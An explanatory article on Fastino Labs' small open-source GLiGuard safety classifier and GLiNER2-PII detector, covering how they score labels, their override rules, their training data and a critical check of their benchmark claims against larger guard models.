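# Fastino Labs' GLiGuard and GLiNER2-PII models and the Pioneer agent that helped build them

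## What Fastino released and what it claimed

GLiGuard and GLiNER2-PII are two small open-source language models that Fastino Labs, an AI company in Palo Alto, California, released in May 2026. GLiGuard judges whether messages to and from a chatbot are harmful. GLiNER2-PII finds personal data in text, such as names, card numbers and passwords, so that other software can mask it. Neither model can hold a conversation. Each has about 300 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, while the larger guard models that Fastino compared with GLiGuard have 7 to 27 billion. Fastino says its two models match or beat bigger ones from Meta, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and that its AI agent, Pioneer, produced training data for both.

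### A company built on small models

Ash Lewis and George Hurn-Maloney founded Fastino in 2024 and launched it publicly that November with $7 million in pre-seed funding. Insight Partners and M12, Microsoft's venture arm, led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fastino launches with $7M to release high-performance task-optimized AI models* (2024), and GitHub's chief executive at the time, Thomas Dohmke, also invested. Khosla Ventures led a $17.5 million seed round in May 2025, which brought total funding to about $25 million. Simplify's *fastino.ai*, a profile on a jobs site, lists 11 to 50 employees.

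Fastino's pitch has hardly changed since the start. In Insight Partners' *Fastino Launches TLMs (Task-Specific Language Models) with $17.5M Seed Round*, Jon Chu, a partner at Khosla, argued that big companies paying for the largest models mostly care about a few narrow tasks. He said a small model trained only for those tasks could do them better and run on ordinary processors. Fastino called its first products "task-specific language models" and sold them for a flat subscription. The tasks included redacting personal data.

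Guarding a chatbot and masking personal data both suit this argument well. They are narrow jobs that have to run on every message or document passing through a system, so a slow or expensive checker makes the whole system slower or more expensive.

### Models that write and models that label

The large language models behind chatbots are decoders. A decoder generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Each new token requires another forward pass, which is one run of the input through the model. An encoder processes a whole text in a single forward pass and outputs scores or labels instead of new text.

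A guard model checks another model's prompts and responses for harmful content. Most guard models are decoders, which write out a verdict much as a chatbot writes a reply. Mary Newhauser and Urchade Zaratiana, who wrote Fastino's launch posts for both May models, argue in *GLiGuard* that this approach uses text generation for what is really a classification problem. They grant decoders one advantage, flexibility. A developer can describe a new safety policy in ordinary language, and the model can apply it with no change to its architecture. To compete, an encoder needs some other way of taking instructions.

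The second job is detecting personally identifiable information (PII). A PII detector has to locate the personal data in a text, not just decide whether the text contains any. It marks each item with a span, a stretch of text defined by the positions of its first and last characters. In "Call Dana on 555-0142." the name spans characters 6 to 9 and the phone number spans characters 14 to 21. Masking software can then overwrite those characters and leave the rest alone.

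Each span also has a type, and the types matter because different organisations want to hide different things. A shop may need to keep a card's expiry date for its transaction records but mask the three-digit security code. A detector that labels both only as "financial information" is of little use to that shop.

Fastino made both models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning needs labelled examples, and these are hard to get for PII because nobody is allowed to share the documents that would be most useful for training a detector. Synthetic data is appealing because a model writes the examples, so they expose no real person. Pioneer produces such data, among other things.

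### The GLiNER family

In both cases, Fastino fine-tuned GLiNER2, the second generation of the GLiNER family. The original GLiNER, presented in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, does named-entity recognition, the task of finding the people, places, companies and similar items that a text mentions.

Older models for this task have a fixed list of labels. Their last layer has one output for each label in the training data, so a model trained on "person", "place" and "company" has no output for passport numbers. Adding one means collecting new examples and training again.

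GLiNER takes as input a text and a set of labels naming the things to look for, and scores how well stretches of the text fit each label. Fastino Labs' *GLiNER2-PII* model card gives an example that pairs a sentence about the announcement of the iPhone 15 in Cupertino with the labels "company", "person", "product" and "location". A user can remove every label except "product", or add one for dates, without changing the model's weights.

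This gives an encoder much of the flexibility people otherwise use decoders for, but a model that accepts any label may not be good at every label. Researchers therefore have to measure its "zero-shot" performance, which is its performance on labels that weren't in its training data. By Fastino Labs' own account, the first GLiNER beat ChatGPT at zero-shot entity recognition, and also beat fine-tuned language models of up to 13 billion parameters, at less than 1/140 of their size.

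GLiNER2 followed in 2025 and added the ability to classify whole texts and extract structured data, such as the fields of a form. It can do both, along with entity extraction, in a single forward pass. Its input is the text plus a schema, which lists the tasks and labels. Fastino says that without fine-tuning, GLiNER2 nearly equals OpenAI's GPT-4o at entity recognition (0.590 against 0.599 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and runs about 2.6 times faster on a standard processor. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is dated. Fastino gives GLiNER2's size as 205 million parameters in some places and 0.3 billion in others.

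Each of the two May models uses half of what GLiNER2 can do. GLiGuard uses the classification half. Its schema lists verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe", and the model picks among them for the text as a whole. GLiNER2-PII uses the extraction half, with a schema of 42 kinds of personal data. Fastino later trained a single model on both datasets, and Fastino Labs' *GLiNER2-Guardrails-PII-Multi* reports that it performs on par with the two separate models. Fastino Labs' *Introducing GLiNER2.5* (2026), dated 24 August, describes a new version of the base model that predicts where an entity starts and ends, instead of going through candidate spans as GLiNER2 does.

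### Precision, recall and F1

Fastino's accuracy claims use a score called F1, which combines two simpler measures. Suppose a batch of emails contains 10 pieces of personal data, and a detector marks 12 spans, 8 of them correctly. It has made 4 false alarms and missed 2 real items.

- Precision is the share of the detector's findings that are correct: 8 out of 12, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the real items that it found: 8 out of 10, or 0.80.
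- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low. If a second detector marks 40 spans in the same emails and catches all 10 real items, its recall is 1.00 and its precision is 0.25. The ordinary average of those numbers is 0.63, but the F1 is 0.40.

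F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, but a buyer may care more about one than the other. In redaction, a false alarm hides a harmless word, while a miss leaves someone's bank details visible, so many buyers would accept poor precision to get high recall. The balance is less obvious for a guard model, because a miss lets a harmful request through and a false alarm blocks a harmless one. If users run into too many false alarms, the operator may switch the guard off.

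Fastino gives GLiGuard's scores out of 100 and GLiNER2-PII's out of 1, so 47 on the first scale is 0.47 on the second. GLiGuard's scores are macro-averaged, which generally means calculating F1 for each class and then taking the plain average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

### April and May 2026

Fastino released Pioneer before the two models. It published a paper on the agent on 10 April 2026 and opened the agent to customers on 21 April, according to *Pioneer* (2026), a listing on Product Hunt, a site for new software. Pioneer runs on a large language model. A customer describes a task in plain words, and the agent gathers or generates data, fine-tunes a small model and tests it. In *Introducing Pioneer*, Fastino Labs promised "a series of open source models fine-tuned with Pioneer" for high-volume tasks.

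The next day, 22 April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model for finding and masking PII, and described its accuracy as state of the art. The papers on GLiGuard and GLiNER2-PII are both dated 11 May. Fastino published the launch post for GLiNER2-PII on 14 May and claimed in its first sentence that the model beat Privacy Filter. It released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

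### What Fastino claimed

The claims come from Fastino's own posts and vary in strength. The strongest is on the Pioneer website, where Fastino Labs writes that each of its open models "outperforms larger proprietary and open-source alternatives on its task."

For GLiGuard, Newhauser and Zaratiana are more careful and do not present it as the most accurate guard model. They write that its "accuracy matches or exceeds models that are 23 to 90 times its size" across nine safety benchmarks, and that it runs up to 16 times faster. They name three models that it outperforms, from Meta, Google and NVIDIA, and two that score higher on average, PolyGuard-Qwen on prompts and Qwen3Guard-8B on responses. The lower end of the size range, 23 times, fits the rivals with 7 billion parameters, but the smallest of the three models that Fastino says it outperforms has 8 billion, or about 27 times GLiGuard's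 size.

Fastino claims more for the second model. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Newhauser and Zaratiana write that it "outperforms OpenAI's Privacy Filter, NVIDIA-PII and other leading PII models on accuracy" and call it "the most accurate PII model available". Elsewhere they call it the most accurate system they tested, which is a much narrower claim because they compared it with four others on one benchmark. The company's founders, posting on Hacker News as neon_share, described it as "outperforming OpenAI's Privacy Filter and all existing GLiNER PII variants".

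Four famous company names thus stand for five quite different models, and no single Fastino model competes with all of them:

| Company | Rival model | What it is | Fastino's competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | LlamaGuard4 | Guard model, 12 billion parameters | GLiGuard |
| Google | ShieldGemma | Guard model, 27 billion parameters | GLiGuard |
| NVIDIA | NemoGuard | Guard model, 8 billion parameters | GLiGuard |
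| NVIDIA | GLiNER PII | PII detector with more than 55 categories | GLiNER2-PII |
| OpenAI | Privacy Filter | PII detector, 1.5 billion parameters, 8 fixed categories | GLiNER2-PII |

These are specialised models that the companies published for the same narrow jobs, not flagship chatbots, and some are related to Fastino's. According to its *GLiNER-PII Model Overview*, NVIDIA built its detector on GLiNER large-v2.1, an earlier member of the same family. The other two detectors in Fastino's comparison are also GLiNER models, one from Knowledgator and one published under the name "urchade", Zaratiana's first name. The exception is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI made by converting a text-generating model to label tokens.

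Newhauser and Zaratiana make modest claims about Pioneer's role in the two launch posts. They say they used the agent to generate "supplemental synthetic data" for GLiGuard after early versions of the model confused similar kinds of harm. They describe a much bigger role for it in GLiNER2-PII, saying that it generated all 4,910 training examples and that "the core breakthrough" was in that data. In both posts they describe the fine-tuning as their own work, and they never say that Pioneer built most of either model.

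Fastino did make that kind of claim about other models three months later. On 11 August 2026, it announced a finance model and a healthcare model, both built on a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model. Open Source For You reported that an autonomous system called the Fastino Fine-Tuning Agent had carried out all their post-training, from collecting the data to choosing the final version.

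## How GLiGuard reaches a verdict on a prompt or response

GLiGuard's neural network scores every label in the schema, and a few fixed rules then turn the scores into a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Everyone who downloads the model gets the same network, but the rules are separate from it, and Fastino has published more than one version of them.

### One pass through the model

Take the prompt "Like a gun?" and a schema with two tasks. The first asks whether the prompt is safe or unsafe. The second asks what kind of harm it contains and, to keep the example short, offers only "violence and weapons" and "benign". The software writes the schema out as text and puts it in front of the prompt, with special tokens to mark the parts. In the notation of Newhauser and Zaratiana's paper on GLiGuard, a P token opens each task, an L token comes before each label, and a separator divides the schema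 from the prompt:

> P *prompt safety* L *safe* L *unsafe* P *prompt toxicity* L *violence and weapons* L *benign* (separator) *Like a gun?*

"Prompt toxicity" is the name of the harm task in Fastino's code.

The encoder processes this sequence in one forward pass and outputs a hidden state for each token, a list of 768 numbers representing the token in its context. Each hidden state depends on the tokens both before and after it, so the hidden state of each L token depends on the prompt, the task name and all the other labels. In a decoder, a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the hidden states of labels placed before the prompt would contain no information about it.

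To classify the text, GLiGuard uses only the hidden states at the L tokens. Each goes through a small network with two layers. The first layer expands the 768 numbers to 1,536 and sets the negative ones to zero, an operation called ReLU. The second reduces them to a single number, the label's score. If e is the hidden state and s the score,

s = w · ReLU(We + b) + c

where W, b, w and c are weights that the model learns in training. DanKau, in *G2-Guard (ONNX)*, gives these layer sizes for a converted copy of the released weights. They work out at about 1.2 million parameters, less than 1% of the model.

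All labels in all tasks share this small network. It has no output reserved for any single label, such as "violence and weapons", so the information that distinguishes that label from "benign" must already be in the hidden states. Users can therefore add or remove labels without changing the weights.

### The four tasks

Fastino trained GLiGuard on four tasks, two of which apply to both prompts and responses.

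| Task | Applies to | Labels | How many can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prompts and responses | Safe, unsafe | One |
| Refusal | Responses | Refusal, compliance | One |
| Harm category | Prompts and responses | 14 kinds of harm, plus "benign" | Several |
| Jailbreak strategy | Prompts | 11 kinds of attack, plus "benign" | Several |

The harm categories include violence, self-harm and child safety, as well as copyright violation, political manipulation and "regulated advice", which means legal, medical or financial guidance from someone without the authority to give it. The last category is "other".

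A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to break its safety rules. The 11 jailbreak labels name the method used, such as "roleplay bypass", "social engineering" or "obfuscated attack". The "multi-step attack" label covers gradual escalation over several messages. GLiGuard processes each prompt on its own, so it can recognise this kind of attack only if a single message reveals the pattern.

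Refusal is a separate task because a harmless response may or may not be a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind GLiGuard's main training dataset, gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A chatbot might explain how, or it might refuse because of the word "kill". Both responses are harmless, but an operator who wants to count needless refusals has to tell them apart.

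To check a response, the user puts "Response:" in front of it and can also include the original prompt for context, which can matter a lot. For example, "Mix these ingredients and pack them into a sealed container" could come from a pickle recipe, but Newhauser and Zaratiana's GitHub page for the model shows GLiGuard labelling it unsafe when no prompt is included.

### From scores to labels

In the safety and refusal tasks exactly one label has to win. GLiGuard turns their scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

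pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

and returns the label with the highest probability. Suppose that for "Like a gun?" the label "safe" scores 1.2 and "unsafe" scores 0.4. The exponentials are 3.32 and 1.49, so "safe" gets 3.32 / 4.81, or 69%, and "unsafe" gets the other 31%.

In the harm and jailbreak tasks several labels may apply at once, so they don't compete for a shared 100%. Each score goes separately through the sigmoid function:

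p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

GLiGuard returns every label with a probability of at least 0.5, which is the same as a score of at least 0. If "violence and weapons" scores 0.3, its probability is 0.57, so GLiGuard returns it.

When no label reaches a probability of 0.5, GLiGuard returns the most probable one, however low its probability. For example, if "violence and weapons" has a probability of 0.3, "benign" has 0.25 and everything else is lower, the output is "violence and weapons".

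Newhauser and Zaratiana used the 0.5 threshold in all their benchmarks. The example code on GitHub and on their model card sets it to 0.4 for the harm and jailbreak tasks, so any raw score above about −0.41 counts. A developer who copies the examples gets a more sensitive guard than the one Fastino tested.

### The override rules

In the GLiGuard paper's results, a text counts as unsafe if the safety task returns "unsafe" or the harm task returns anything other than "benign". With the scores above, the safety task gives "Like a gun?" a 69% probability of being safe, but the harm task returns "violence and weapons" at 57%, so the verdict is unsafe. Those scores are invented, but the prompt is a real one that Newhauser and Zaratiana list among GLiGuard's false alarms. The benchmark labels it safe, and the model flagged it as violence.

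A single "unsafe" result is enough for an "unsafe" verdict, so the rule doesn't weigh 69% against 57%. Comparing them wouldn't make sense anyway, because the first figure is a share divided between two labels and the second is the probability of one label taken alone. The harm task gives GLiGuard 14 more chances to catch something the safety task missed or to raise a false alarm. The fallback adds to these chances, since a harm label at 30% can decide the verdict if nothing else scores higher.

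All harm labels also count equally. A score of 51% for "regulated advice" gets a prompt marked unsafe, as does 99% for "child safety". An operator willing to let a chatbot discuss medicines can leave "regulated advice" out of the schema or write their own rule that allows it.

The paper also describes a jailbreak override, which marks a prompt unsafe if the jailbreak task returns anything other than "benign". The default configuration, which produced the reported results, does not include the override because adding it slightly lowered the average score on prompts.

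For responses, another override works in the opposite direction. If the refusal task returns "refusal", the response counts as safe. This override can lower recall, because if GLiGuard mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal, it cancels a correct "unsafe" verdict. The mistake is easy to make because some responses open with a refusal and then comply, and Rao and colleagues warned their annotators about such responses. Newhauser and Zaratiana write that their overrides can add to recall without reducing it, but that holds for the harm and jailbreak overrides, which can only turn "safe" into "unsafe", and not for the refusal override.

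### Which rules apply where

GLiGuard's reported results leave out the jailbreak override. In the launch post, Newhauser and Zaratiana write that detecting any jailbreak strategy automatically makes a prompt unsafe, and the GitHub page includes this override among the rules "used in benchmarks". But the page also quotes an average of 87.7 on prompts, which the paper's comparison gives as the result without the override. With the override, the average is 87.3.

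Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, includes GLiGuard in any-guardrail, a library that gives different guard models a common interface. The library's documentation describes its own rule for turning GLiGuard's labels into a verdict. The rule counts jailbreak labels and ignores harm labels, although the library still reports the harm labels.

| Where the rule appears | A prompt is unsafe if | A response is unsafe if |
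|---|---|---|
| Paper, reported results | The safety or harm task flags it | The safety or harm task flags it |
| Paper, description of the method, and GitHub page | The safety, harm or jailbreak task flags it | The safety task flags it and it is not a refusal |
| Mozilla.ai's library | The safety or jailbreak task flags it | No separate rule |

With the scores above and no jailbreak label, "Like a gun?" is unsafe under both of Fastino's rules but safe in Mozilla.ai's library, even though the weights and scores are identical. The paper's appendix also doesn't explain how refusals fit in. It has a formula for each combination of the safety, harm and jailbreak tasks, but none includes the refusal override, and Newhauser and Zaratiana report no test of its effect.

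### What GLiGuard learned from

Most of GLiGuard's training data comes from WildGuardTrain, which the Allen Institute for AI and two universities released in 2024. It has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. Its labels indicate whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

In the launch post, Newhauser and Zaratiana call it "a dataset of 87,000 human-annotated examples". Their paper also describes the labels as human, and Fastino Labs repeats this in its post on the later model that combines moderation with PII detection. It is wrong. By Rao and colleagues' own account, the labels came mainly from GPT-4:

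- About 87% of the items are synthetic. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses, and GPT-4 labelled the responses from open models so that the researchers could re-sort any that didn't match the intended label.
- Another 1,888 prompts come from logs of real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter, supplied their labels.
- The remaining 9,491 prompts come from older datasets that people wrote. GPT-4 labelled these too.

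People checked a sample of 500 items. Their majority vote matched 92% of GPT-4's labels for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses.

The mix-up probably comes from WildGuardTest, a separate, human-labelled test set published with the training data. Three annotators judged each of its 1,725 prompt–response pairs. They often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful responses, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human labels for the training set would have been noisy too. Still, GLiGuard largely learned to reproduce the judgement of a GPT-4 model from early 2024, and people disagreed with that model on harmful responses in almost one audited case out of five.

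WildGuardTrain has no labels for GLiGuard's 14 harm categories or 11 jailbreak strategies, so Fastino used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to add them and supplemented the data with examples from Pioneer. GPT-4.1 received each unsafe text with its safety label and had to pick one harm category and, for prompts, one jailbreak strategy. Safe texts automatically got the label "benign" for both tasks.

This shortcut saved money, but it made the jailbreak labels misleading. WildGuardTrain contains 16,513 synthetic prompts that ask for something harmful directly, without a jailbreak attempt. As the paper describes the procedure, GPT-4.1 could not answer "none", so it gave each of these prompts a jailbreak strategy anyway. The dataset also contains 15,750 harmless prompts that do use jailbreak tactics, which Rao and colleagues included so that a guard would learn not to flag a prompt for its style alone. All of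 these got the label "benign". In this data, safe prompts are labeled "benign" and unsafe prompts get one of the 11 strategies, so the jailbreak task mostly learns what the safety task already covers. Its choice among the 11 strategies may still be informative.

GPT-4.1 also assigned only one category to each text, while GLiGuard can return several. Any ability GLiGuard has to detect two harms in one prompt must come from somewhere other than these labels, perhaps from Pioneer's examples.

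### The loss and the training schedule

During training, the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct labels, and each step adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a task with one winner, the loss is the cross-entropy,

loss = −log p(correct label)

which is close to 0 when the correct label has a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. For a task where several labels may apply, GLiGuard adds up a separate term for each label:

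loss = −Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. The total loss is the sum over all tasks in the schema. If "Like a gun?" were a training example with the correct answers "safe" and "benign", the safety task would contribute −log 0.69, or 0.37. The 57% score for "violence and weapons", which should be 0, would contribute −log 0.43, or 0.85. Training would therefore adjust the weights mainly to lower the violence score.

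Newhauser and Zaratiana found in early experiments that the model was too confident, so they added an entropy regulariser, a term that discourages probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

They also vary the schema during training, because users will send schemas of all kinds:

- Label shuffling puts the labels in a new random order at every step, so the model can't learn that, say, the first label is usually right.
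- Label dropout removes each label with a probability of 15%. All 15 labels of the harm task survive together only about 9% of the time, so the model rarely trains on the full list.
- Task removal deletes a whole task with a probability of 5%, which prepares the model for users who want only one or two verdicts.

The paper gives two figures for the learning-rate warm-up that can't both be right. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights, and during the warm-up it rises from zero. Newhauser and Zaratiana say this takes 10 steps, or approximately 5% of training. Fastino trained the model for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with 8 examples per step, so those figures would mean 200 steps in total and only 80 examples per epoch. But one pass through WildGuardTrain takes about 10,845 steps, and 20 passes take about 217,000. Ten steps are less than 0.005%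 of that, while 5% would be a full epoch. The paper's list of settings gives "10 / 0.05" for the warm-up, so the most likely explanation is that someone read two alternative settings as one. The error probably makes little difference to the finished model, but anyone repeating the training has to guess which number Fastino used.

The paper and the launch post also give different starting points for training. The paper says it began from DeBERTa-v3-base, a general-purpose encoder from Microsoft, with new scoring layers set to random values. The launch post says it began from GLiNER2-base-v1, which already had trained scoring layers. The released files support the launch post. DanKau found that they contain a DeBERTa-v3-base encoder, but also the GLiNER2-base-v1 version of a component that is different in the other GLiNER2 models.

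### Contradictory labels and GLiNER2.5

In the data that GPT-4.1 labelled, no safe text has a harm category and no unsafe text is "benign". GLiGuard's output can break this pattern because the model picks the labels for each task separately. It can return "safe" in one task and "violence and weapons" in another. It can also return "benign" and "violence and weapons" within the same task, because each label has its own sigmoid.

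The override rules settle the verdict in such cases but don't change the labels, which is a nuisance for anyone who uses the labels themselves. Newhauser and Zaratiana suggest using harm categories in audit logs and to decide where to send a flagged message, but a log entry labeled "safe, violence and weapons" doesn't help the person reviewing it.

GLiNER2.5, the new August 2026 version of the base model, has a feature for this called constrained classification. The user declares which labels can go together, and the software considers only those combinations. Fastino's *GLiNER2.5 Base* model card gives an example with computer commands. One task identifies the user's intent (read, write or delete) and another identifies the command's effects. An "implies" rule requires the intent "delete" to come with the effect "delete", and an "excludes" rule prevents the intent "read" from coming with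 that effect. For a command to delete a temporary file, the model returns "delete" for both tasks.

Choosing labels jointly doesn't change the network's scores. Fastino's online demo shows GLiNER2 choosing labels task by task and GLiNER2.5 choosing them jointly from the same scores. GLiGuard's full prompt schema has 2 safety labels, 15 harm labels and 12 jailbreak labels, which allow about 268 million combinations before any rules apply. The software offers both an exact search and a beam search, which keeps only a limited number of promising combinations as it goes.

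Fastino Labs calls the resulting outputs "valid by construction", meaning that they obey the declared rules, though they can still be wrong. Users also have to request the feature, because the ordinary classification command ignores these rules even in GLiNER2.5. All of GLiGuard's published examples use that ordinary command.

Joint decoding can also reverse a verdict. Suppose a moderation model used joint decoding with a rule that "safe" excludes "violence and weapons", and ranked combinations by multiplying their probabilities, which is the standard method. For "Like a gun?", "safe" with violence would score highest at 0.69 × 0.57 = 0.40, but the rule forbids it. "Safe" without violence would score 0.69 × 0.43 = 0.29, and "unsafe" with violence would score 0.31 × 0.57 = 0.18. The model would therefore answer "safe", whereas GLiGuard's override gives "unsafe". "Safe" is correct for this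 prompt, but a real threat with the same scores would also get through.

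## How accurate GLiGuard is against larger guard models

In Fastino's comparison, GLiGuard scores within two points of the best guard model on prompts and ranks second of seven on responses. The second-place rank depends on a single benchmark, where GLiGuard's score is far above any that other researchers had published.

### Nine benchmarks and six rivals

Five of the nine benchmarks consist of prompts. OpenAI Moderation contains texts labelled under OpenAI's content policy, and Aegis 2.0 covers a broad range of harms. SimpleSafetyTests is a list of 100 plainly harmful requests. HarmBench is a larger set of harmful requests for testing how well models resist attack. WildGuardTest is the human-labelled companion to GLiGuard's main training data. Newhauser and Zaratiana report these F1 scores:

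| Model | Size | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 74.1 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 68.8 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 72.1 | 80.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 88.9 | 88.0 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA) | 8B | 81.0 | 86.8 | 98.5 | 75.2 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
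| LlamaGuard4 (Meta) | 12B | 73.5 | 70.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 27B | 80.5 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.6 |

The other four benchmarks consist of chatbot responses. HarmBench is used again, this time with answers to its requests. SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which come from overlapping teams, contain answers rated for harm. XSTest checks whether a guard wrongly flags harmless exchanges that look dangerous, like the one about killing a Python process.

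| Model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| GLiGuard | 91.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 82.4 |
| NemoGuard | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 75.9 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 70.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 71.1 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 62.9 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 66.5 |

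GLiGuard beats the guards from Meta, Google and NVIDIA on both the prompt and response averages. Only Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, beats it on both. WildGuard and PolyGuard do better than GLiGuard on prompts and worse on responses.

WildGuard is the most useful comparison because Rao and colleagues trained it on the same data that makes up most of GLiGuard's training set. It is a decoder 23 times GLiGuard's size but scores only 0.3 points higher on prompts. This is good evidence, at least for prompts, for Fastino's main argument that a small encoder can learn about as much from this data as a much larger decoder.

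GLiGuard is clearly weak on two benchmarks. It scores 69.0 on OpenAI Moderation, ahead of only Qwen3Guard, and 74.3 on XSTest, ahead of only PolyGuard and 20 points behind WildGuard. Newhauser and Zaratiana describe GLiGuard as consistent across the prompt benchmarks, but they support this with its scores on Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and WildGuardTest and leave out the 69.0 on OpenAI Moderation.

### The SafeRLHF score

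GLiGuard scores 84.5 on SafeRLHF, and the next best model scores 70.5. Excluding this benchmark moves GLiGuard's response average from just ahead of WildGuard's to six points behind it. The averages are then about 88.6 for Qwen3Guard, 88.5 for WildGuard, 82.1 for GLiGuard and 82.0 for NemoGuard.

GLiGuard's very good result on SafeRLHF is a reason for suspicion because other models don't show a similar pattern. GLiGuard scores 3.4 points higher on SafeRLHF than on BeaverTails. Rao and colleagues and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) together give scores on both benchmarks for 21 other systems, including GPT-4. All 21 score lower on SafeRLHF than on BeaverTails, most of them by 15 to 23 points, and the highest SafeRLHF score among them is 72.1.

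The main training data can't explain this, since WildGuard was trained on the same data and scored 64.2. The override rules can't either, since GLiGuard scores 84.9 with the safety task alone. Pioneer's extra examples might have helped, but Fastino generated them to separate similar kinds of harm, which wouldn't obviously help more on this benchmark than on the others. It seems more likely that Fastino used a different sample of SafeRLHF or calculated the score differently. GLiGuard's second place on responses is therefore doubtful until someone runs GLiGuard and WildGuard on the same copy of the test, which anyone could do because the weights are public.

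### Tests with no harmless prompts

SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure false alarms. A guard that flagged every text would score 100 on both.

This matters most for the comparison with NVIDIA. GLiGuard leads NemoGuard by three points on prompts because of HarmBench, where it scores 99.0 against NemoGuard's 75.2. That is a real weakness in NemoGuard, which missed about 40% of the harmful requests. But on the three prompt benchmarks that include harmless texts, NemoGuard averages 83.1 and GLiGuard 80.6. On responses, the two are level if SafeRLHF is left out. Fastino's claim to outperform NVIDIA's guard therefore depends on HarmBench for prompts and SafeRLHF for responses. GLiGuard's lead over LlamaGuard4 and ShieldGemma is more reliable, because it stays ahead of both in all these calculations.

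The same two benchmarks also influenced Fastino's choice of override rule. Newhauser and Zaratiana tried four rules for prompts and adopted the one with the highest average:

| Rule for calling a prompt unsafe | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety task only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm (adopted) | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
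| Safety or jailbreak | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

Researchers normally make such choices on separate validation data, because picking the best of several options on the test data inflates the result. Here that adds at most 0.7 points, and GLiGuard would rank fourth on prompts under any of the four rules.

The bigger problem is that the harm override's 0.7-point gain comes from SimpleSafetyTests (up 4.3 points) and HarmBench (up 3.2), which have no harmless prompts to flag by mistake. On the three benchmarks that do, the override lowers the average from 82.0 to 80.6. Most chatbots receive mainly harmless messages, so many operators would probably do better with the safety task alone. On responses, the average is 82.7 with or without the override.

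Rao and colleagues drew WildGuardTest's prompts from the same synthetic data as WildGuardTrain, so the prompts should resemble the training data of both WildGuard and GLiGuard. This could inflate both models' scores. But without WildGuardTest, GLiGuard's prompt average is still 87.7, and the top four models stay in the same order.

### Copied scores and a missing small rival

Fastino almost certainly copied its rivals' accuracy scores, since all 54 (nine for each of six models) match those in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* to the decimal. Most of WildGuard's scores date back to a 2024 paper by Rao and colleagues.

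Fastino tested GLiGuard itself but copied its rivals' scores from other labs' publications. This is common and spares a small company the cost of running a 27-billion-parameter model, but labs can get quite different results for the same model. On Aegis 2.0 prompts, the Qwen team reports a score of 72.5 for the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, while *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports 79.9. For most models in both papers, the two scores differ by only about a point on this test, but even that is more than the 0.3 points that separate GLiGuard from WildGuard on either average.

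The Qwen team's tables also include the smallest of the three Qwen3Guard models, which Fastino left out. It has 0.6 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLiGuard. On Fastino's nine benchmarks, it averages 87.4 on prompts and 81.9 on responses, less than a point behind GLiGuard on each. When SafeRLHF is excluded, it leads GLiGuard by almost five points on responses.

| Model | Prompts, all five tests | Prompts, three tests with harmless texts | Responses, all four tests | Responses, without SafeRLHF |
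|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 89.4 | 82.8 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.7 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.0 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 87.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 87.4 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 86.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 84.6 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
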